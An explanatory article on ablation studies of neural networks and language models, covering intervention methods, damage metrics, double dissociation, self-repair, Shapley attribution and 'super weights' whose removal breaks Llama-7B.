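# What happens to a neural network's many abilities when one of its parts is removed or disturbed

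## Networks, interventions and measures of damage

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern those operations, until the network's outputs fit its training examples. Nobody decides what each weight should do. A trained large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can therefore translate, recall facts and write code without anyone having a record of which of its billions of weights each ability depends on.

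To learn how a trained network's abilities depend on its parts, researchers remove or disturb one component (a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or any other part they can alter separately) and test what the network can still do. Removing a component completely is called ablation. Perturbation is the broader term for any disturbance, from slight noise to complete removal. Some ablations impair one ability, some impair a family of related abilities, and a few disable all of them. Such broad damage is comparable to the effect of antagonists, drugs that block the normal activation of a receptor in the brain and so can disturb many functions at once.

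The method comes from brain research, where experimenters have for over two hundred years removed or destroyed tissue to learn its function, as Lillian, Meyes and Meisen recount in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). Their paper applies the method to a small network that steered a robot as it guided a metal loop along a bent wire. They split one layer into ten groups of neurons and set the weights of one group at a time to zero. Removing each kind of group shifted the robot's motion in a consistent direction, but no single removal wholly destroyed a movement. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues removed single units from a classifier of handwritten digits with thirty hidden units. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, with the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 most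 affected; removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, chiefly on the digit 1; and removing a third lowered it by 1.4 points. Barrett, Morcos and Macke note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) that silencing a single biological neuron is technically difficult, whereas in an artificial network researchers can silence any neuron and record the activity of all the others.

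In machine learning, "ablation study" can also mean training a model again without some design feature, such as a type of layer, and comparing the finished models. Lillian and colleagues liken this to a parameter search rather than to surgery. The difference matters because training can compensate for a missing part. When Meyes and colleagues damaged a large image classifier and then trained it further, a single round recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer removed. Retraining without a feature therefore shows whether a network can learn the task some other way, whereas ablating a trained network without further training shows what its present weights depend on.

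### A transformer's forward pass

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A forward pass, which is one run from input to output, begins by splitting the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looking up a vector of d numbers for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of transformers and puts d at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

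Each layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token to another. At every position, each head computes three shorter vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. An output matrix maps this average back to length d, and the head adds the result to the stream.

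The second half is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down projection, to get back to length d. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and there are typically 4d neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times its own row of the down projection to the stream, in the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026). A neuron can therefore move the stream along only one line, by an amount that depends on the input.

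With h for the stream, and leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer in a form equivalent to this:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the network normalises the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give the probabilities for the next token.

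In a small example, the stream has three dimensions and the MLP has two neurons, whose rows in the down projection are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If their activations on some input x are 2 and 1, the MLP adds 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 1) to the stream. If everything else has contributed (1, 0, 1), the stream is then (5, 3, 2). Removing the MLP's contribution leaves (1, 0, 1).

Every later component takes its input from this altered vector. A later neuron with input weights (1, 0, −1) would have received 5 − 2 = 3 and now receives 0. But a neuron with input weights (3, −4, 0) receives 3 in both cases, because its weights are perpendicular to the change. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads, which work on small subspaces of the stream (sets of directions within it), can avoid interacting altogether in this way. Normalisation removes some of this independence. In its simplest form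 it divides the stream by its length, up to a constant, and the length has dropped from √38 to √2. The second neuron's input therefore rises from about 0.49 to about 2.12, although it would be unchanged without normalisation.

Damage also lasts, because what a component adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A missing contribution leaves a gap that persists in the same way, and later attention heads can carry its effects to other token positions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat altering one component as normally affecting all components in later layers; confining the change to a single connection requires a special technique called path patching. Some newer designs do not simply sum component outputs. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes networks that keep a list of earlier outputs from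 which later layers can select, and damage could well spread differently there.

### Ways of disturbing a component

There is more than one way to remove a component. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so an ablation has to replace that output with something. In the table, a(x) is the component's contribution on input x, here the (4, 3, 1) of the toy MLP. Suppose the reference data consist of x and a second input, x*, on which the neurons' activations are 0 and 3, so that the MLP adds (0, 3, 3). The average contribution is then (2, 3, 2).

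| Intervention | Formula | Toy stream, formerly (5, 3, 2) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a(x) → 0 | (1, 0, 1) | How does the network do with nothing at all from this component? |
| Mean ablation | a(x) → average of a over reference inputs | (3, 3, 3) | Does it matter that the component's output varies with the input? |
| Resample ablation | a(x) → a(x*), for another input x* | (1, 3, 4) | Does the network need the response to this input rather than to another? |
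| Added noise | a(x) → a(x) + ε, with ε random | (5.5, 2.5, 2) for ε = (0.5, −0.5, 0) | How exact does the output have to be? |
| Zeroing a weight | W[i, j] → 0 | (1, 3, 2) when the entry 2 in the first neuron's row goes to 0 | Does the network depend on this one connection? |
| Projecting out a subspace | h → h − UUᵀh | (1, −1, 2) for the direction (1, 1, 0) | Does later computation use what lies in these directions, whichever component put it there? |

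Zero ablation is the oldest and simplest of these. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with bringing it to attention heads in 2019, when they zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stresses that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from that mean. For the toy MLP, this split is (4, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 2) + (2, 0, −1). Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which is one reason a component can look vital under one method and dispensable under the other.

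Resample ablation tests different things depending on which input, x*, supplies the replacement. If x* is random, nearly everything about x disappears from the component's output at once. Choosing x* deliberately can make the test much narrower. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" replaces what the network has computed about the landmark but preserves the language and sentence form. Activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt change the language and keep the landmark. Researchers usually call this controlled version activation patching.

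Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a component's output with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call such methods total ablation and add one of their own, which replaces the output with the constant that hurts performance least. Adding noise is only a partial ablation, because the original signal is still present, and how much of it remains usable depends on the size of ε. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examine a version that adds noise at the start of the network, to the embeddings of the key tokens, at a level of three times the standard deviation of token embeddings.

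Zeroing a weight changes the network itself rather than one run of it, so the change applies to every input, though its effect varies. In the toy MLP, the deleted entry belongs to the first neuron, whose activation on x* is 0, so the deletion has no effect on that input. Deleting the entry is also a smaller intervention than ablating the neuron, which would remove the whole row and leave the stream at (1, 1, 2).

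Projection instead removes a subspace from the stream and leaves every neuron and head in place. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted subspace, so UUᵀh is the part of the stream h inside that subspace, and subtracting it leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h is (5, 3, 2) and the unwanted direction is (1, 1, 0), subtracting (4, 4, 0) gives (1, −1, 2), which has nothing left along (1, 1, 0). This erases everything the neurons and heads have written along that direction up to this point, but a later layer can write along it again unless the projection is repeated after each layer.

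### Measuring the damage

The effect of any intervention is the difference in some score between the intact and the altered network, usually averaged over many inputs. What counts as damage therefore depends on the score chosen.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most familiar, but it needs a baseline. If guessing would be right with probability c, accuracy relative to chance is

(accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

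which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for guessing. The digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues fell from 94.6% to about 50.1% when it lost its most important unit. With ten roughly equally common digits, c is about 0.1, and the relative score goes from 0.94 to 0.45: badly hurt, but with nearly half of its advantage over guessing intact. The same fall on a test with two options would have taken the score from 0.89 to practically zero. Without this correction it is hard to compare tasks at all, and so hard to judge the breadth of an ablation, meaning how many distinct tasks it impairs and how evenly. Small differences near zero deserve little weight, since guessing on a hundred four-option questions has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A score well below zero is another matter, as it points to answers that are systematically wrong.

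Perplexity needs no test questions, only ordinary text. At each position the network assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p )

The quantity inside the brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which language models minimise in training. Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens. A network that always gave them probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A network that had lost everything it learned and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens would give p = 1/V at every position. The average of −ln p would then be ln V, and the perplexity would be exp(ln V) = V, or 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

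A perplexity above V is therefore worse than guessing uniformly. The network gives the correct tokens a probability below 1/V on (geometric) average, and since probabilities sum to one, the missing share goes to wrong tokens. This means the network is confidently wrong, though not necessarily everywhere, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability and a few near-zero values can raise it greatly. A network that gave the correct token probability 1/2 nine times out of ten, and 10⁻²⁰ the tenth time, would have a perplexity of about 190, compared with 2 if it gave 1/2 every time.

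Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence drops the correct answer altogether and compares the altered network with the intact one. Zhang and Nanda take the intact network's next-token probabilities P as the reference and measure how far the altered network's probabilities Q have moved from them:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before the ablation and Q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) after it. The divergence is 0.7·ln 7 − 0.1·ln 7, or about 1.17. It can detect shifts too small to change the top-ranked token, which accuracy would miss, but it doesn't show whether the prediction got better or worse. If the third token were correct, the ablation would have improved the prediction, and the divergence would still be 1.17.

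## What a deficit shows about the part removed

A lower score on one task is weak evidence about what the removed component did, because the same ablation may also have lowered every other score. Researchers can check this with a component-by-task matrix, a table with one row per component and one column per task. Each cell shows how much removing that component reduces performance on that task. In the invented example here, the intact network scores 90 on every task, and the cells give the points lost.

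| Component removed | Translation | Arithmetic | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| B | 2 | 55 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 50 |

Removing A lowers translation performance by 70 points and harms the other two tasks about as much. A therefore looks like a bottleneck, a component that many computations pass through but that doesn't carry out any particular one of them. Someone who tested only translation might well call A a translation component.

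B and C form a double dissociation because removing B impairs arithmetic but not recall, while removing C impairs recall but not arithmetic. If we had only B's row, arithmetic might simply be the task most easily impaired by any disturbance. C's row rules that out, because removing C lowers recall by 50 points and barely affects arithmetic.

*The Neuroscience Lens*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website that applies the standards of brain research to language models, traces this logic to the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice (1988). It describes double dissociation as the test of specificity that interpretability researchers most often skip. They show that removing some set of heads impairs the task they are studying, but don't measure the effect on other tasks. The page also suggests summarizing a row as a ratio, which one can calculate as the damage to the component's own task divided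 by the average damage to the others. For B this is 55 / 2.5 = 22. For A, if translation counts as its own task, it is 70 / 70 = 1. Such ratios are unreliable when the denominator is small. A loss of two or three points is within the noise of a hundred-question test, so B's true ratio could as easily be 10 or 100.

The way a network is damaged can also change the pattern of deficits. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated simulations by Lambon Ralph and colleagues with a small network that stores knowledge about animals and artefacts. In one replication, cutting connections impaired naming in general, whereas adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of artefacts, as in the original. But when they trained the network on an earlier study's examples and cut connections, the naming of artefacts was impaired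 more. They traced the discrepancy to the training examples, specifically to how many features each category had and how often those features occurred together. Because the two kinds of damage differed in type, not location, a network can show a dissociation between animals and artefacts without having separate parts for them. In a second network, which produced routine sequences of actions, four of the five kinds of damage had equivalent effects. A double dissociation is therefore more convincing if it appears under different ablation methods.

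### Necessity and the power line

A component is necessary for a task if the network fails at the task without it, but it implements the task, or part of it, only if it carries out some of the steps. *The Neuroscience Lens* illustrates the difference with a factory's power line. Cutting the line halts everything the factory makes, though the line has no role in any particular manufacturing process. Similarly, wiping the residual stream at the first layer ruins every task because every later component depends on it, but the steps specific to arithmetic or translation happen elsewhere.

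Even a deficit in only one ability does not establish what the removed part does. B in the example might do sums, or it might convert digits into a format that another component needs to do them. B's row would look the same in both cases.

Other experiments can narrow down what a deficit shows. One is to run the network on a prompt it gets wrong, insert the component's activation from a prompt it gets right, and see whether the right answer returns. This tests whether the component's output is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary. The philosopher Carl Craver (2007), as reported in *The Neuroscience Lens*, counts a component as part of a mechanism only if changing the component alters the behaviour and changing the behaviour alters the component. For a language model, testing the second condition would mean training away an ability and then checking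 whether the component had changed, which researchers rarely do.

Even a component that passes both tests remains unexplained until someone can say what it does. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies of language models locate a component with a causal effect but don't specify what operation it performs. Neuroscientists likewise knew for a long time which circuits were involved in speech, but understood what the parts of those circuits did only once they had proposed computational steps to look for.

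Any claim about a set of components also requires a comparison with the damage from removing random sets of the same size. Suppose a researcher removes 20 heads she believes handle arithmetic, and the arithmetic score falls by 30 points. If removing 20 random heads lowers the score by 25 points on average, her choice of heads accounts for only 5 of the 30 points, but if the average is 2 points, it accounts for 28. The sets have to be the same size because damage tends to grow with the number of parts removed. One random set isn't enough, since it might include a bottleneck, and it makes sense to draw the sets from the same layers as the heads being tested.

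### Three games on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) filled in a component-by-task matrix for the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari game console. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, disturbed them one at a time, and recorded whether each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) got as far as drawing its first frame.

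Disturbing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 stopped none. (These counts add up to 3,511, but the paper gives the total as 3,510.) A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors, the sort of finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Each transistor is part of some simple device, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, and a game fails if it requires that device before the first frame. The transistor isn't specific to the game, and the pattern would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

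About 44% of all transistors stop every game when disturbed. With a baseline that high, finding that Donkey Kong depends on a particular transistor would mean very little.

Jonas and Kording think the experiment could have been more informative if they had been able to isolate a single operation, for instance by having the processor do the same piece of arithmetic at every step. On this view, the problem was that the matrix's columns were games. A game uses many operations, and columns for adding, comparing and storing might have given rows that made sense. The same worry applies to language models, because translation, or general knowledge as a benchmark measures it, is surely more like a game than like a single operation.

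A processor may be a poor model of a brain or a trained network, since engineers designed it and it has far less redundancy. Jonas and Kording accept that there are large differences and warn against generalising from processors to brains. They argue that if the method cannot make sense of a small machine with only one type of transistor, there is little reason to trust it on something more complicated. This seems right, but the 44% is not an estimate for neural networks. Jonas and Kording disturbed each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently "on", rather than by removing it. A stuck transistor can interfere with others as well as failing to do its own job, and the counts do not separate these effects.

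### Where broad damage comes from

A row like A's can have at least three causes. One is shared use, in which the component performs an operation that all the tasks require, as the games require an adder. *The Neuroscience Lens* warns that heads which copy earlier tokens are useful for many tasks and easy to mistake for parts of a task-specific mechanism. Another is dependence on an upstream part, which, like the processor's clock or power line, supplies something that later components need to run but performs none of the tasks' own steps. Finally, the ablation may produce off-distribution activations, which are internal states unlike any the network met in training. Later components can then respond erratically, and the damage comes from the replacement value rather than from the loss of the component. Removing certain single neurons breaks every ability of a large language model, so it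 matters a good deal which of these explanations applies.

Li and Janson address off-distribution activations by dividing the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The replacement value may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion is evidence of what the component contributes.

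Their own method, optimal ablation, is meant to keep spoofing low. It holds the component at the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_a(X), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact network's prediction on input X, and M_a(X) is its prediction with the component's output held at a. The loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

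Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they do at least as much damage as a*. The same is true of resample ablation with a random input, because its damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as a*. All of these methods delete everything that the component's output conveyed about the input, so any damage beyond that of a* must be spoofing.

A small calculation shows how large the excess can be. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and that the loss is the square of the error in this output. Zero ablation is off by 4 or by 6 and costs (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Resample ablation is right half the time and otherwise off by 2, so it costs 2. The best constant is 5, which is always off by 1 and costs 1. Losing the distinction between 4 and 6 accounts for a single point of damage. The other 25 points from zero ablation are there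 only because 0 is so far from anything the component normally outputs. (With a squared error the best constant is always the mean. In a transformer it generally isn't.)

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task in which the network has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured with the standard methods on this task is spoofing. Inserting activations from a matched prompt with other names ranked the components in nearly the same order as optimal ablation (rank correlation 0.91), but that requires prompts designed by hand for the task.

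Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but does not eliminate it, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because any value that a component can take may convey something to later layers. It also finds no damage from removing a component that outputs 7 whatever the input, since the best constant is then 7, even if setting the output to 0 would destroy every ability. This result is appropriate if the aim is to find out where the network processes information, but it does not show what would happen if the component failed. When an upstream part carries information that varies with the input, optimal ablation cannot distinguish it from a shared operation, because removing either one harms many tasks. To separate them, a researcher has to find out what the component's output represents.

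The best constant depends on the task, so a row of the component-by-task matrix might hold the component at one value for translation and at another for arithmetic. The row's cells would then describe several damaged networks instead of one. For judging breadth, it would be better to choose a single constant for all the tasks together.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating a single component may cause no deficit, even though the intact network was using it, if other components can do the same work. This redundancy resembles the receptor reserve in some tissues, which lets them respond fully after a drug has blocked some of their receptors.

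The best-documented case is again the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where three of the 144 attention heads, the "name movers", help write the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact network favours the right name over the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

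Backups are hard to find because, in an otherwise intact network, ablating a completely dormant backup has no more effect than ablating a component that does nothing at all. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. Gong and colleagues therefore start from a set of components already known to be important. They ablate each remaining component twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and look for components whose ablation has a larger effect when the set is missing. With the name movers as the known set, this procedure ranked a backup above a head that was not a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network and 50% for guessing.

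Their control was stricter than a random set of equal size. They picked the 16 trios of heads, out of 5,000 random ones, that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much damage their removal did and in how far it shifted the network's outputs. Removing these trios did not expose the backups (the figure was 40%, if anything below guessing). The backups evidently become important when the name movers are missing, rather than after any damage of similar size.

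Researchers call it self-repair when later components change their output after an ablation and so reduce the harm. This happens within one forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas the image classifier of Meyes and colleagues regained its accuracy through further training. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda carried out the most systematic study until then and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

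Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their view nothing new switches on after an ablation. Some later components always push against the signal of an earlier one, and they push less when that signal is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters then varied this core signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. Within that range, a later component's contribution E to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

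E(λ) = own + γ·λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, one with own = 1 and γ = −1.5 contributes −0.5 in the intact network, 1 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = −1. Someone who compared only the intact network with an ablated one would think the component had switched from hindering the verdict to helping it, although its response to the core signal was the same throughout. If own were 1.5, the component would contribute 0 in the intact network and appear dormant. Some of the backups that other researchers have found could therefore be counterweights whose two terms cancel.

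Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. But the share of counterweights may well be different elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their claim to have found the one explanation goes beyond their evidence, since three of the ten heads they could test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small did not follow the line.

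Partial cancellation is common in undamaged networks too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's contribution tends to point partly against that of the layer before. The cosine similarity between the two is typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. The strength of the correction also depends on how strongly the previous layer contributes. Removing a layer's contribution should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it, which reduces the net damage. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern, so the self-repair in GPT-2 probably has another cause.

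Model size makes a considerable difference. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the indirect-object task in six models from the Pythia suite, which all had the same training data. The six range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They began with D, the direct contribution of the removed heads to the margin between the right name and the wrong one. If nothing else in the network changed, the margin would fall by D. The actual fall is

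H = D − R − B − N

R is how much the right name's score rises because heads that normally lower it do so less after the ablation. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at a D of 0.5 logits. The smallest model made up for about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before the damage. The largest made up for only about 0.12, so its margin fell by 0.38. Suppression explains part of this difference. The suppressing heads subtract 1.1 logits from the margin in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release. Its other heads also helped less. In a test with D near 0.8, the other heads offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the release of suppression in the smallest model, compared with 9% in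 the largest. Self-repair also occurred without zero ablation. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, with deliberately poor settings, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution but the margin fell by only 0.54.

The trend also held in OPT, another family of models, but both families are old and this is a single task. The experiments of Ahmad and colleagues suggest that compensation is still considerable in some newer models of moderate size. Still, the Pythia results undermine any inference from small models to large ones, since a removal that does no harm at 410 million parameters may be damaging at 12 billion.

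Whether the measured damage is too small depends on the mechanism. Suppose a component adds 5 points to a score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Removing the component then lowers the score by 3 points, which is less than the component's own output but equal to its net effect in the intact network. If a dormant backup takes over instead, the ablation makes the component look idle even though it was producing the result.

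### Dividing the credit

Redundancy also makes it hard to say how much each part contributes to a network's performance. Suppose a network scores 90 when intact and 10 when parts P and Q are both removed.

| Parts present | Score if P and Q are interchangeable | Score if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| P only | 90 | 10 |
| Q only | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Suppose removing two parts of a network together lowers its score by 80 points. If the parts are interchangeable, removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. If both are necessary, removing either one alone lowers it by the full 80 points. Adding up the losses from the single removals therefore gives 0 points in the first case and 160 in the second, although removing both parts lowers the score by 80 in each case.

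The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. It imagines the parts joining an empty network one after another, and averages what part i adds on arrival over every possible order:

φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all n! orders

Here n is the number of parts, S is the set of parts that joined before i, and v is the score. Two parts, P and Q, can join in two orders. If they are interchangeable, P adds 80 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. If both are necessary, P adds 0 when it joins first and 80 when it joins second. In both cases, P and Q each have a Shapley value of 40.

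The values now add up to 80, as they should, but they no longer show whether the parts are interchangeable or both necessary. An interaction term can distinguish the two cases. It takes the joint contribution of the pair and subtracts what each part contributes when the other is missing. For interchangeable parts this is 80 − 80 − 80 = −80, and for parts that are both necessary it is 80 − 0 − 0 = 80. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive result indicates synergy.

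Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a network that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network, which had only 19 neurons and 51 connections. It averaged 337 points a game, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people. They removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Even this small network had too many combinations to test, since 51 connections have about 2 × 10¹⁵ subsets. They therefore estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations.

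Cutting one connection, from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single removal. But removing neuron 0 altogether, with all 11 of its connections, had little effect. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without this inhibition, neuron 0 becomes so active that it overrides the other outputs, and the player stands idle until it gets shot. If the connection from neuron −4 is also removed, neuron 0 stays quiet and the player performs normally again. Removing a second part can thus undo the damage from removing the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, which researchers first described in cats with brain lesions.

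Removing the connection from neuron −4 alone made no particular difference, so an experimenter who relied on single removals would have dismissed it. Its Shapley value was strongly negative because the connection froze the player when the inhibitory connection was absent. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that double dissociations are open to the same error, since they also depend on removing one part at a time. They also recorded how much each removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. These changes matched the results of the single removals but not the Shapley values, so a researcher who took the match as confirmation would have become more confident in the wrong ranking.

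Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to identify which connections deserved attention, but they had to examine the activity of the neurons involved to work out the mechanism. They studied a single game, which amounts to one column of a component-by-task matrix. To judge breadth across tasks in the same way, a researcher would have to record every task's score for each sampled combination, in a network with many thousands of times as many parts.

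## Weights and neurons whose loss breaks every ability

Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights, and setting one particular weight to zero ruins its output. The intact model continues "My favorite condiment is" with "mustard", but the damaged model produces a jumble of symbols and characters. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such a weight a super weight.

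In a component-by-task matrix, a super weight would have large losses in every column, like component A in the invented example. Tracing the weight's effect through a forward pass helps explain why.

### From one weight to the next word

The super weight of Llama-7B is in the down projection of the third layer. In Llama's MLPs, the gate projection and the up projection each compute a number for every neuron from the residual stream, and the neuron's activation is essentially the product of the two. At one token position, neuron 7,003 of this layer has a far larger activation than the others. The super weight connects this neuron to dimension 3,968 of the residual stream. The MLP adds to this dimension a sum of thousands of terms, each an activation times a weight, and the term from neuron 7,003 outweighs the rest. This produces an enormous value in one dimension at one position, which Yu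 and colleagues call the super activation. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing this value, so it persists through the network at the same size and in the same place, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight reduces the super activation by 75%.

The same reasoning makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues ran a model on one prompt and recorded the largest number going into and coming out of each down projection. When both spiked in the same layer, the neuron with the input spike and the dimension with the output spike gave the weight's position. They then set that weight to zero and repeated the search until the spikes subsided. Most models had no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six. They list one of OLMo-7B's four in the 25th of its 32 layers, although they write that the super weight is always in an early layer.

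Removing the super weight shifts probability from words with specific content to function words and punctuation. In Llama-7B, the average probability of "the" roughly doubles, while a full stop becomes about five times as likely and a comma about ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

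Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-7B. The first column of scores is the average accuracy on seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity (WikiText-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
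| Super weight zeroed, super activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance. A model that guessed on the six multiple-choice tests and got nothing right on LAMBADA would average about 29%, so an average of 35.1% is close to guessing. A perplexity of 1,211 is still far below 32,000, the number of tokens in Llama's vocabulary, which is consistent with a model that retains some information about which words are common and little else.

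The last row of the table shows the results of a test of whether the super weight matters only because of the super activation. Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears, and report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the scores in this row for two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%. Restoring the activation undid only about a tenth of the damage to perplexity, measured as cross-entropy loss.

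Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the ablation independently. They zeroed published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in all five. In Mistral-7B a single weight was enough to make it infinite and to lower accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%. OLMo-7B behaved differently. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its ARC-Easy accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test compares the perplexities of the four given answers and takes the lowest as the model's choice, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank the right answer first. (Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of OLMo-7B's four listed super weights, which may also have spared some accuracy.)

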